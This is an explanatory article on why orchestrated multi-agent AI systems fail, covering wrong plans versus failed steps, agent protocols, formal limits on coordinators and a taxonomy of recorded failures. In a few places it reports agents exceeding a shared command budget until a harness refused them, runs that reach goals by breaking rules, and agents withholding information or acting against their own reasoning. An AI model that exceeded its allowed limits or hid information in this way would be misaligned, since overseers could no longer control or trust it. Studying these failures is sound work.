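# Wrong plans and failed steps in orchestrated multi-agent AI systems

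## Orchestrated systems, and the difference between a wrong plan and a failed step

A large language model on its own produces text. An AI agent is such a model running in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, known as a tool call, to run a search, query a database or execute some code. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input for the next turn. The harness is the code around the model that builds its input, runs its tool calls and can refuse them. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* uses "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own process, and "workflow" for systems in which code written in advance fixes the path.

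An orchestrated multi-agent system puts one model in charge of others. The orchestrator (also called a planner, supervisor or coordinator) divides a task, assigns the parts and combines the results. A worker (also called an executor or sub-agent) is a model or agent that carries out one assigned part. Developers use this arrangement when they cannot list the subtasks beforehand. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of refactoring a codebase, where someone must work out how the files depend on one another before knowing which to change. A model, rather than a programmer, therefore writes the plan, which consists of the subtasks, their order, who does each, and how to combine the results.

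If that plan is wrong, the system fails even if every message arrives and every worker follows its instructions. Much of the machinery for detecting failed steps misses the problem because no step has failed.

### One run, from request to answer

In an invented example, a buyer at a building firm asks for the cheapest supplier of 2,000 site helmets that meet the safety standard EN 397. The firm has eleven suppliers on file.

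The harness gives the orchestrator the request and a list of available workers, and the orchestrator writes a plan. In *Kaer* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems that can replan under security rules, a plan is an ordered sequence of subtasks with exactly one agent for each. Other designs use a graph so that independent subtasks can run at the same time. The orchestrator's prompt in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) specifies such a graph and separates planning from execution with the line "You are the Planner, not the Executor." The plan for the helmets has twelve steps: eleven price lookups in parallel, then a comparison. The plan omits the EN 397 standard.

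The orchestrator then gives one worker the subtask "find the unit price for 2,000 helmets from supplier D", and gives ten others the same subtask for other suppliers. Whether a worker notices the omission depends partly on its prompt. The worker prompt in *E$^3$-Orch* (2026), a system that trains orchestrators by reinforcement learning, includes the user's overall task, labelled "for context only", and ends with an instruction not to attempt anything beyond the stated subtask. A worker with that prompt would have "EN 397" in its input but also instructions not to act on it. The orchestrator prompt in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) requires every subtask to be self-contained, which makes the orchestrator responsible for passing on whatever the worker needs to know. Both rules are sensible, since a worker that strays from its subtask duplicates another's work, but both make workers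 less likely to repair the plan.

Each worker now runs its own small loop. It calls a price tool, reads the result, perhaps calls the tool again, and reports back. Anthropic stresses that agents need "ground truth" from their environment at each step, such as the results of tool calls. Here those results are correct, and supplier D does charge €9.40 a helmet. The orchestrator compares eleven correct prices and names D. The run stops because no subtask remains. Developers often also cap the number of turns, for runs that would not end by themselves. But D's helmets have no EN 397 certificate, and the cheapest certified ones cost €11.20, from supplier G.

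The system might have changed course at some points. The orchestrator in *Kaer* evaluates progress after every subtask and replans if the output, or lack of output, indicates that execution has failed, but no output in the helmet run indicates that. The prompt in *Recognize Your Orchestrator* is more permissive because it allows new tasks when the material gathered so far reveals new requirements. Under that prompt, a product page with the words "not certified for site use" might have prompted a check if a worker had passed the words on.

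A company could also keep its requirements outside the plan. *The Orchestration of Multi-Agent Systems* (Adimulam, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) describes such a design for a lender. A planning unit splits each loan application into data extraction, risk assessment, compliance review and fraud screening, and a separate policy unit adds the lending regulations and the bank's risk thresholds. The paper proposes this architecture but reports no test of it. Its appeal is that a standing rule in the policy unit can still apply when a careless plan omits it. A requirement that one buyer mentions once doesn't have this protection unless someone copies it into the policy unit.

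### Properties of a plan and properties of a finished run

A plan is correct if carrying out every step exactly as written would meet the user's goal. That is plan correctness. Execution reliability is how likely it is that messages, tool calls and steps go through as written. Plan correctness belongs to something that exists before any work starts, and execution reliability to the machinery that does the work, so a system can be good at either and bad at the other. For the helmets the four combinations come out like this:

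| | Every step goes as written | Some step fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Right plan** (look up prices and certificates) | The system names G, as the buyer wanted | A worker misreads G's price, and the system names a dearer certified supplier |
| **Wrong plan** (look up prices only) | The system names D, on eleven correct prices | The system names D or some other supplier, on a list with an error in it |

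A plan can also include every necessary step and still be wrong because the steps are in the wrong order. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) gives the example of an agent that computes quarterly revenue with several tools and runs the calculation too early. The sum is numerically valid but isn't the quarter's revenue, and the later steps use it.

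An inspector can tell a failed step from a wrong plan by checking each step against its instruction. Error signals are a less reliable test, because some failed steps are latent faults, which produce no error signal. For example, a worker might mistake the price of a box of ten helmets for the price of one and return a well-formed number, which the comparison then uses as if it were correct. That step fails the check because the worker was told to find a unit price. In the original helmet run, all twelve steps pass, and an inspector has to go back to the buyer's own sentence to find the problem.

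People usually also ask whether a finished run followed the required steps and rules (procedural correctness) and whether its result is what the user asked for (goal-level correctness). An examiner judges the procedure by reading the trace, the recorded sequence of inputs, messages, tool calls and outputs, but the trace may not be enough to judge the goal. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent's transcript may end with an announcement that the flight is booked, while the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Goal-level correctness also requires the reservation to be for the flight the traveller wanted.

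The two pairs are related, but not one to one. By the definition of plan correctness, a right plan and sound execution together guarantee goal-level correctness. Goal-level correctness does not guarantee that the plan was right, because a bad plan can succeed by luck.

Procedural correctness is harder to judge because it depends on who set the required steps. The helmet run followed its own plan perfectly but got the goal wrong. If the firm requires a certificate check for every purchase of protective equipment, the run fails on procedure too. A run can also reach the goal by breaking a rule, such as by taking G's price from a confidential bid. If that run is still scored as a success, it is a corrupt success. Graders can also err in the other direction. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of a customer-service benchmark and got the user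 a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen, but the test marked the run as a failure.

### What plans and steps each contribute to the success rate

The following figures are invented, and only the relations between them matter. Suppose an orchestrator writes a right plan with probability *p* = 70%, and each of *n* = 12 steps succeeds with probability *q* = 99%. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = p\,q^{n} = 0.70 \times 0.99^{12} \approx 0.70 \times 0.886 \approx 0.62$$

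About 62% of runs succeed. Another 30% fail by plan, and in the remaining 8% a right plan comes to grief in execution. (Some 3% of runs have a wrong plan and a failed step together. They count as plan failures here, since repairing the step would not save them.) Changing one figure at a time gives:

| Plan right | Each step succeeds | Runs that succeed | Fail by plan | Fail by execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
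| 70% | 99% | 62% | 30% | 8% |
| 70% | 99.9% | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| 70% | 100% | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 80% | 99% | 71% | 20% | 9% |
| 70% | 95% | 38% | 30% | 32% |

Cutting step errors to a tenth raises the system's success rate by seven points. Better execution alone cannot raise it above 70%, but an orchestrator that plans correctly 80% of the time raises it to 71% with no improvement in the steps.

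In the bottom row, where each step succeeds 95% of the time, more runs fail in execution than in planning, so a developer in that position should repair the steps first. *LLM-as-Code* (2026), which argues for moving control decisions out of the model and into ordinary code, notes that longer runs are less likely to be fully correct if each decision has an accuracy below 100%. Anthropic multiplies success rates in the same way for repeated attempts at a task. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

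Making steps more reliable also changes the mix of failures. At 99% reliability per step, roughly 27 runs in 100 complete all twelve steps correctly but give a wrong answer, and these runs make up 70% of all failures. At 99.9%, they make up 96%. If a team improves only execution, nearly all of its system's remaining failures will eventually look like clean runs.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently of each other and of the plan, that every step matters, that nobody retries anything, and that a wrong plan never succeeds. Reality is looser on every count:

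- Eleven workers built on the same model will tend to share mistakes. For a given error rate per step, shared mistakes bunch together in fewer runs, so more runs come out clean than the formula predicts.
- A misread price at the dearest supplier often does no harm.
- Luck can matter a good deal. If half of all suppliers held the certificate and price had nothing to do with it, the prices-only plan would name the right supplier half the time. If all wrong plans were like that, the ceiling would be 85%.

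The lucky case also shows that the definition is too loose, because carrying out the prices-only plan does meet the goal in that case. A plan must count as correct only if it would reach the goal whatever prices the workers find.

A wrong plan differs from a failed step in how it can be repaired, even though the arithmetic works if planning is counted as a thirteenth step with poor reliability. *LLM-as-Code* comes close to counting it that way, since it treats each decision of an orchestrating model, such as which page to fetch next or when to start writing, as a draw from a probability distribution. When a lookup fails with an error message, a harness can retry it with one more call. Nothing in the helmet run prompts anyone to retry the plan, and running the same twelve steps again would produce D again. Taxonomies such as MAST, which sorts failures in recorded runs by kind, are one way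 to start investigating empirically how failures divide in real systems.

### What message protocols guarantee

Much of the engineering around agents has gone into delivering messages. The two most important open standards for this are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent delegate work to another. Both are widely used. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the July 2026 version, reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main MCP software kits.

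Under MCP, a tool publishes its name, a description and a schema, a machine-readable list of the fields a call must contain and their types. A tool may also publish a schema for its results, in which case Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, requires the server to return results that fit it. The same document defines two kinds of error. A protocol error answers a call to an unknown tool or a malformed request. A tool execution error reports a problem in the work itself, such as a departure date in the past, so that the model can correct the call and try again. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, from the developer documentation, classes a tool execution error as a successful result with an error flag, because the exchange of messages succeeded. The lookup for supplier D raises neither kind of error, because the tool exists, the request has the required fields,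 and €9.40 is a number.

A2A covers a larger unit of work. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a builder's guide to the version frozen in March 2026, reduces the protocol to four objects: an agent card that advertises what an agent can do and how to reach it, a task, the messages about it, and the artifacts it produces. The format has few requirements for content. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, an artifact must have an identifier and at least one part.

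A2A also treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client does not get its tools, memory or internal plan. If the remote agent makes its own plan, the orchestrator cannot inspect it and must go by the result and the state of the task. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines the state "completed" as a task that has finished successfully. In the sample server that Ghumare prints, the agent's own code posts that state directly after the result, with no check in between. This is demonstration code, and a production server could add one.

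*Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) sorts what a protocol can offer into three layers. The communication layer delivers messages reliably and securely. The syntactic layer fixes their form so both sides can parse them. The semantic layer helps both sides understand the same thing, and includes ways to ask for clarification, keep a shared context and verify that an action preserves the intent behind it. The paper rates 18 protocols on three features per layer, mostly from the official specifications, so the ratings describe designs, not measured behaviour. Most protocols did well on transport and message format, but support for shared meaning was sparse, which leaves developers to supply it through prompts and custom code. MCP got no credit for clarification, context or verification, while A2A got full credit for clarification and context and partial credit for verification.

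Their recurring example is an agent told to book a flight to Springfield. Under A2A, the receiving agent can ask which Springfield. The rating for MCP seems a little harsh on this point, at least now, because the July 2026 specification lets a tool answer a call with "input required" and ask for a missing parameter or a confirmation. Earlier versions also allowed this over an open connection.

For the helmets it makes little difference. "Springfield" prompts a question because the instruction is visibly incomplete. "Find the unit price from supplier D" has no visible gap, and the worker and the orchestrator interpret it identically, so they can agree on the subtask even when it does not serve the user. The semantic layer that Yuan and colleagues sketch as an ideal would go further and attach to each operation a machine-checkable statement of the intended outcome and the criteria for success.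 That statement could include EN 397, but the orchestrator would have to write it in, and the orchestrator had already dropped the standard.

### Verification and validation

Engineers had names for this distinction long before language models. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives Barry Boehm's 1984 wording, in which validating means asking "am I building the right product?" and verifying means asking "am I building the product right?" *the difference between verification and validation* (2010) reproduces an answer from an FAQ that its author drafted for a NASA facility in the 1990s. According to that answer, verification helps establish whether software is of high quality but does not ensure that the system is useful. *System Verification*, in the systems engineering reference SEBoK, also ties validation to working on the right problem.

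Verification means checking that each worker returned the price it was told to find, and the helmet run passes. Validation means asking whether a list of prices answers the buyer's question. These terms match the newer ones closely but not exactly, because validation in the engineering sense includes what the customer actually needs. If the buyer had typed the number of the wrong standard, a plan could be correct for the request and still lead to a useless purchase.

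The vocabulary has also drifted, and work on agents now uses "verifier" for any model, program or person that checks a plan, a step or a result. The term doesn't specify what is being compared, which depends on the information the verifier is given. A verifier that sees the plan and the workers' reports but not the buyer's sentence can confirm that all eleven prices are right, but it cannot find out that the helmets needed a certificate.

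## Formal limits on what a coordinator can plan from partial reports

An orchestrator, like a verifier, can lack the information it needs. Even if its workers report accurately and it reasons well, the reports may not determine which plan is right. Two papers from autumn 2026 analyze this problem mathematically. Both start from the condition that a coordinator can guarantee an action is right only if the action is right in every state of the world consistent with what the coordinator knows.

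Just before the final comparison in the helmet run, the orchestrator has eleven correct prices and no certificates. The right answer is supplier D if its helmets meet EN 397 and another supplier if they don't. The prices fit both cases, and no single supplier is right in both. An orchestrator that is allowed to ask for the certificates first does have a safe action, so the condition depends on what the coordinator is allowed to do as well as on the information it has.

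### The observation-aliasing theorem

Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves the condition in a general form. Let $C(x)$ be the set of valid actions when the world is in state $x$, and let $\Omega(x)$ be what the decision maker observes in that state. For a language model, the observation is everything in its input. A policy $\pi$ assigns one action to each observation. A policy that always picks a valid action exists exactly when

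$$\bigcap_{x:\,\Omega(x)=y} C(x) \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every observation } y.$$

Suppose a policy $\pi$ always chooses a valid action. When it observes $y$, it takes the same action $\pi(y)$ in every world that produces $y$, so $\pi(y)$ must be valid in all of them. The intersection of those worlds' sets of valid actions therefore contains $\pi(y)$. Conversely, if this intersection is nonempty for every $y$, picking one action from each gives a policy that is always valid.

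Heng calls this the Observation-Aliasing Impossibility Theorem. "Aliasing" is an older term from reinforcement learning for situations that look alike to the learner. The theorem is close to a restatement of its definitions, but it rules out many remedies because the proof does not depend on how sophisticated the policy is.

Guessing doesn't help much either. Suppose *k* worlds look the same to the orchestrator and no action is valid in more than one of them. A randomised policy chooses its action from the same distribution in all *k* worlds, so its success probabilities add up to at most 1, and in at least one world it succeeds with probability at most 1/*k*. Any of the eleven suppliers might be the cheapest certified one, so an orchestrator that has only the prices can guarantee at most a 1 in 11 chance of choosing correctly. A hint of *b* bits raises the guarantee to $1/\lceil k/2^b \rceil$.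 In the helmet example, three bits would guarantee a 1 in 2 chance, and four bits would guarantee the correct choice.

These are worst-case figures. An orchestrator that always names the cheapest supplier may often be right by luck, but it will be wrong whenever that supplier lacks the certificate.

More agents don't help if they only talk among themselves. Each first-round message depends only on what its sender has observed, and each later message depends on that and on earlier messages. By induction, the conversation is a function of what the agents jointly observed at the start, so two worlds that look alike to the whole team produce the same conversation and the same decision. Randomness can change the decision but doesn't help the agents tell the worlds apart. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use information theory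 to reach a parallel conclusion, that messages computed from a context cannot carry more information about the answer than the context itself.

The corollary does not cover a fact that one worker saw but left out of its report. If the worker assigned to supplier D had read "not certified for site use", the team could have told the two worlds apart by sharing what its members knew. Heng classes that omission as a failure of protocol, not an impossibility. The orchestrator still could not tell the worlds apart, because it can act only on the information it receives.

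### Tests with a missing fact

Heng tested the theorem on 40 tasks using OpenAI's gpt-6-sol. Each task contains a log of 60 events in which three teams commit, revert or re-apply changes to one shared parameter, and the model must name the current version. In one condition the log is complete. In the other, Heng blacked out the last event, which left three possible answers, so guessing would get about 13 of the 40 tasks right.

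| What the model had | Solved, last event visible | Solved, last event hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Low / medium / high reasoning effort | 40 / 40 / 40 | 12 / 17 / 14 |
| A planner and a verifier | 40 | 13 |
| A majority vote over five samples | 40 | 13 (of 39) |
| A tool that could not show the event | 40 | 13 |
| A tool that could show the event | 40 | 40 |
| One sentence naming the current version | 40 | 40 |

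The model could only score near chance because the hidden-event prompts were identical whichever answer was true. Its stated confidence reflected this, falling from 1.0 to between 0.35 and 0.45 when it had to guess. It solved every task when a tool could reveal the event.

Weaker models may be worse at this. In a companion study with 80 new tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved between 0 and 6 without the missing fact, compared with about 27 expected by chance. In 76 tasks it named the version from before the hidden event, as if nothing had changed. That assumption is wrong in every one of these tasks, though it is often right in ordinary work.

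Extra roles can help when they bring in information. Heng reanalysed published runs of TeamBench, a benchmark that assigns planning, execution and checking to separate agents with separate permissions. The full team passed 13.4 percentage points more often than a single agent without the task specification. The team's pass rate was 36.0%, compared with 31.1% for a single agent with the specification, but this difference was not statistically significant once Heng stopped counting missing sign-offs as failures.

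### Pieces that agree in pairs and fit no single world

A coordinator can also have every partial report and still end up with a combined result that could not be true. In Heng's example, three agents work with the length of one steel beam. The design agent converts the length from metres to millimetres. The fabrication agent converts millimetres to inches, but divides by 25 instead of 25.4. The cost agent converts inches back to metres. A beam of 1 m becomes 1,000 mm, then 40 inches, then 1.016 m. Each conversion looks plausible to the two agents that share it, and the discrepancy appears only when the length has been converted all the way back to metres.

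That example is a little easy, because anyone who looked up the factor would catch the error. In a harder example, no single link is wrong. Agents A and B must use the same version of a file format, and so must B and C, but A and C must use different versions. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but not all three.

A theorem from database research shows that pairwise checks are enough whenever the overlaps between agents' data form a tree. The overlaps form a tree when workers share data only with the orchestrator and it holds the shared fields, which is one reason this arrangement often works. Once workers also share data with each other, the overlaps form loops, and pairwise checks can miss errors. For reversible conversions like those in the beam example, carrying one value along a tree of links and then comparing it across each remaining link is a complete check that takes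 little computation. The beam needs one comparison. In simulations with 600 planted errors, this method caught all of them and pairwise checks caught none, as the mathematics implies.

Heng also looked for such loops in public data. Matching programs link terms in one ontology, or formal vocabulary, to equivalent terms in another. A chain of these links can equate two different terms in the same ontology, such as "Author" and "Author of paper". Of 45 networks that matching programs produced between 2018 and 2024, 23 contained such a collision that no pairwise check could detect. The failure therefore occurs outside constructed examples, though these networks did not come from orchestrated agents.

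Heng tested agents on 40 matching tasks that each contained such a conflict. One agent that saw everything left no conflicts. Separate agents that each saw one pair of ontologies left conflicts in nine tasks, and a pairwise check flagged nothing. A check over the whole network removed all nine conflicts, but each agent on a flagged chain dropped its own link. The agents deleted 47 links in total, and accuracy fell slightly below that of the unchecked version.

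### Shared limits and changes that come undone

Agents can exceed a shared budget in the same way. If two agents share 10 units and each checks only its own spending, each can spend 6 and pass its own check. Together they spend 12, which exceeds the budget, but neither agent checks the total.

One TeamBench task allows a planner, an executor and a verifier 20 command runs between them. Heng ran the team five times under each arrangement:

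- **No help:** the team overspent in 5 of 5 runs, with 57 to 72 commands each time.
- **Live count shown to the agents:** it overspent in 4 of 5. The median fell from 70 commands to 29.
- **Harness refuses the 21st command:** it overspent in 0 of 5. Every run stopped at exactly 20, after the harness had turned down between 1 and 32 further attempts.
- **Fixed quotas of 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier:** it overspent in 0 of 5.

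Quotas divide the limit among agents along with the work, which an orchestrator could have done from the start. They are less flexible because one agent cannot use another's leftover share.

Research on single agents gives partial support. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) proposes a tracker that shows the agent its remaining budget at every step, on the hypothesis that the agent will then adapt without extra training. Heng's median suggests that agents adapt somewhat. But *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) concludes that stating a budget in the prompt is not enough, and that agents keep to it better after training with consequences for exceeding it.

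The timing of enforcement also matters. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 budget overruns and tests possible controls, describes a gateway that receives the cost of a call only after the call returns, so it can't block the call that crosses the limit, only the next one.

Enforcing a limit does not make the plan right. Only two of the five runs with the refusing harness passed the task's strict grading. In Heng's first attempt at the experiment, the harness counted entries in an internal ledger while the task's graders counted shell commands, so the guard made no difference, and teams issued 22 to 67 commands against a limit of 20. Someone still has to specify what the harness enforces, just as someone had to copy EN 397 into the plan.

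A harness can also keep track of facts that change after the orchestrator has used them. In the telecom part of τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, the assistant controls the phone company's systems and a simulated customer controls the phone. Heng arranged for a change the assistant had already made to be silently undone. Without a guard, the average score was 0.00. Ordinary checks on each action when it was called raised the score to only 0.07, because the agent treated the job as done and no later action broke a rule. When the harness monitored the completed change and sent one notice after it was undone, the score was 1.00, and the agent redid the change in all 15 episodes.

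In a related test, Heng changed a figure after the assistant read it but before the assistant acted. With ordinary checks, the assistant acted on the old figure in all 10 episodes and still got full marks, because the benchmark does not test for that error.

The experiments are small, with five runs per arrangement for the budget results and 12 altered tasks for the τ²-bench results, both using one model. Heng, the sole author, works at a company, Tote AI, and designed the harness being tested. In the paper's favour, Heng fixed the design of the agent experiments before scoring them and reports that the harness only tied with a conventional dependency tracker on stale documents and with standard numerical methods on an aircraft design problem. Heng expects any mechanism that keeps the relevant state to do equally well.

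### Two accurate reports that leave different work

Heng's theorem identifies when a coordinator gets stuck. In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) study what it takes to get unstuck in a model where the coordinator can go back to the original records. The condition for stopping is the same: some answer must be right in every state consistent with the reports and anything the coordinator has read since. "No plan is possible" counts as an answer and can also be wrong.

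Their main example is a service centre with twelve appointments and regular capacity for eleven. Each appointment may also have a compatible outside provider, whose name appears only in that appointment's record. One named provider solves the problem. A specialist reads each record and may send the coordinator one yes-or-no answer, to one of two questions:

- *Is provider P available?* A yes completes the plan at once. A no leaves open whether some other provider is available.
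- *Is any provider available?* A yes tells the coordinator which record to open, and one reading completes the plan. A no rules the record out.

Both answers are one bit long and both are accurate. To see how much they differ, suppose that each record has a 40% chance of listing nobody and a 10% chance of listing each of six possible providers, odds that the paper uses in its own calculations. Its formulas then give the following for twelve appointments:

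| What the twelve specialists answer | Chance of finishing without a reading | Average readings | Most readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All: "is P available?" | 72% | 0.51 | 12 |
| All: "is any provider available?" | under 0.01% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Ten the former, two the latter | 65% | 0.39 | 10 |

The mixture has the lowest average, so twelve identical specialists should not all get the same question. A developer who judged the reports by how often the coordinator could answer immediately would choose the top row and accept an occasional long search. Ao and colleagues prove that this criterion can be arbitrarily bad. In some cases they construct, recovery takes more work with the reports that are best for immediate completion than with the best reports for recovery, by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of tasks.

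An orchestrator's plan includes the question it asks each worker. When the orchestrator asked eleven workers only for prices, it chose what their reports would contain, and even accurate answers could not make up for the information it didn't request.

Reports can be accurate and still useless. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe a case where one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which was delivered. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. The agents can't determine whether the connectors match by exchanging these estimates, but they can by exchanging the connector types. In the paper's tests on a richer version of this task, the best rule for combining probability reports got 44 of 60 cases right, and a model that received the underlying specifications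 got all 60.

### Missing information and misused information

Ao and colleagues divide a coordinator's probability of error into two parts. Let $H$ be everything available to it at some stage, including the request, the reports and any records it has read. Then

$$\text{risk} = V(H) + e(H), \qquad V(H) = \mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \max_a P(a \text{ is correct} \mid H)\Big].$$

$V(H)$ is the error that remains even if the coordinator always picks the answer most likely to be right given $H$. $e(H)$ is the additional error from using $H$ badly. Thinking longer about the same material can reduce only $e(H)$, but opening another record can reduce $V(H)$.

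Suppose all twelve specialists at the service centre answer no to the question about provider P, and the coordinator must reply without reading any records. With the odds above, its best option is to guess one of the remaining providers for some appointment. That guess is right 11% of the time, so $V$ is 89% for this set of reports. A coordinator that declares the task impossible is almost certainly wrong, so its $e$ is the other 11 points. Careful thought can lower its error to 89% at best, but reading one record first lowers the least achievable error to about 40%.

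Ao and colleagues tested this with language agents on eight scheduling cases. A planner that had only the reports got 5 of 8 right, as did a reviewer with the same reports. A reviewer that could also open records got all 8 right, with 2.25 extra readings on average. The planner and the first reviewer made the best choice the reports allowed every time, so $e$ was zero and reviewing the same reports could not improve the result. Eight cases is a very small sample, but the comparison isolates access to the records as the cause of the improvement. Many developers add a reviewing agent without checking whether it can see anything the planner couldn't.

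Both parts occur in the helmet run, at different times. At the comparison stage the certificates are missing, so $V$ is above zero. But when the orchestrator wrote the plan, it had "EN 397" in its input and could have asked for certificates. That earlier error was a misuse of information, and neither paper's mathematics shows that it was unavoidable. A coordinator also has to notice that something is missing before it will look for it, and it may not notice if it has epistemic miscalibration, a wrong estimate of what it knows.

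Neither paper estimates how many failures in working systems come from missing information. Heng deliberately hid the events and caused the reversals, and Ao and colleagues drew their cases from probabilities they had chosen. Their model assumes that reports are accurate and that records don't change while the coordinator plans.

Sufficient information does not ensure a good plan either. In Ao and colleagues' main agent tests, where coordinators could open records, all 108 decisions were correct, but the cases were small and tidy. Chu and Shen gave a model a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, and it looked up the right entry in 22 of 25 cases. With a larger allowance for reasoning, it got all 25 right, which is consistent with $e$ being the whole error.

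The gap is wider on more realistic material. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on decision tasks built from legal, financial, medical and software documents. Success was 22.9 percentage points lower when the necessary facts were spread across a team than when one model had them all, and a further 19.9 points lower when the agents had to find those facts in source documents. The teams collectively had the information they needed in every case, so the theorem's impossibility result does not explain the losses.

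Sending everything to one orchestrator is not always the best choice. An earlier version of Ao and colleagues' paper contained a theorem that, without new information from outside, no delegated team can beat a central decision maker with access to the same information. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, point out that such theorems assume a central planner whose accuracy doesn't fall as its input grows. They had a model reconcile a ledger, either alone or as a chain of fresh agents that each handled five steps and passed on a short summary. The chain was more accurate at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100 steps), even though the summaries lost information.

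## What recorded runs of agent frameworks show

The mathematics shows when a coordinator cannot know the right plan, but not how often working systems fail for that or any other reason. Researchers study how often failures occur by reading traces, which are records of a system's runs. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), an early large study, sorted the failures it found into 14 types, or failure modes. Several later studies use or dispute this list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

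### How the researchers labelled 1,642 runs

Six experts read 150 traces from five open-source frameworks. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts started without a list of failure types, described whatever went wrong in each run, and continued until new traces showed no new types.

Three annotators then tested whether different people would apply the definitions the same way. In each of three rounds, they separately labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is high, but it comes from 15 traces, and the annotators had spent about ten hours settling their differences, so someone with only the printed definitions might do worse. A further round on two frameworks new to the study gave a kappa of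 0.79.

Reading every trace by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77 with worked examples in its prompt and 0.58 without them. With the examples, it found 77% of the labels the experts had assigned, and about 83% of its own labels matched theirs.

The full collection has 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, which failed at between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. These rates are dated, since most of the runs used models of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet generation, and some used weaker ones. The frameworks also faced different benchmarks, so the rates can't be used to rank them.

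### The fourteen failure modes

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | The result breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Agents redo finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent reverts to an earlier state of the conversation | 2.8% |
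| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents continue when they should stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | A dialogue restarts without reason | 2.2% |
| | Failing to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete data | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | Agents drift from the objective | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something others need | 0.85% |
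| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards a recommendation | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | Agents stop before meeting the objective | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip some or all of the checking | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | Agents check and get it wrong | 9.1% |

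The three categories account for about 44%, 32% and 24%. These total 100%, so they must be shares of all labels rather than of runs, and a run with three failure modes counts three times. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), for example, still uses older figures of 42%, 37% and 21%, which came from a little over 200 traces.

Nearly two thirds of the failures classed as "system design" are agents repeating steps or failing to stop when they should, though the label may suggest planning errors.

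### Where a wrong plan could hide

No failure mode is named "wrong plan" or "wrong decomposition". An annotator who compared the helmet run with the buyer's request would probably choose "disobeying the task specification", because the result ignores EN 397. But a run in which the plan included the certificate and a worker skipped it would get the same label, so someone would still have to find out where the requirement was lost.

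In one example, Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev, a framework that simulates a software company, for a Wordle game with a new word each day. The program used a fixed word list, and still did after they explicitly ruled that out in the prompt. They blame the way the system interprets specifications, which could mean that the design phase planned for a fixed list or that a programmer agent ignored a good design.

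Task derailment also covers both kinds of error. One maths problem says Courtney put a concert's audience at 48, then asks for the audience size according to Courtney. The agents wrongly planned to calculate how far Courtney had overstated the number, did the arithmetic correctly and answered 8. In another run, the agents began with the right plan and correctly worked out that John had spent $4,500 at a market, as the question asked. They then abandoned that plan, calculated how much money John had left and answered $5,500.

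An example of failing to ask for clarification comes from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. A Spotify agent asked its supervisor for an access token, and the supervisor looked for one among the user's stored passwords. A password was then wrongly used as the token. An annotator could label this either a bad plan for getting a token or a bad step in a reasonable plan.

The verification modes record that a check missed an error, regardless of the kind of error. In one run, an agent made an execution error by counting nine quizzes as ten, and nobody noticed. In another, ChatDev produced a chess program that passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but was unusable because no agent had checked it against the rules of chess. MetaGPT, another simulated software company, tested its own chess program by having a knight, a bishop, a rook, a queen and a king each make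 one legal move. A program that let every piece move anywhere would pass those tests, so an agent could carry out the testing plan perfectly and still approve a broken game.

These five modes make up 43% of the labels, but that figure is neither an estimate of the share of plan failures nor an upper limit on it. All five modes can include failed steps, and one wrong plan can receive several labels. A wrong plan can also be labeled as another mode in the table, such as step repetition if agents keep retrying something that cannot work.

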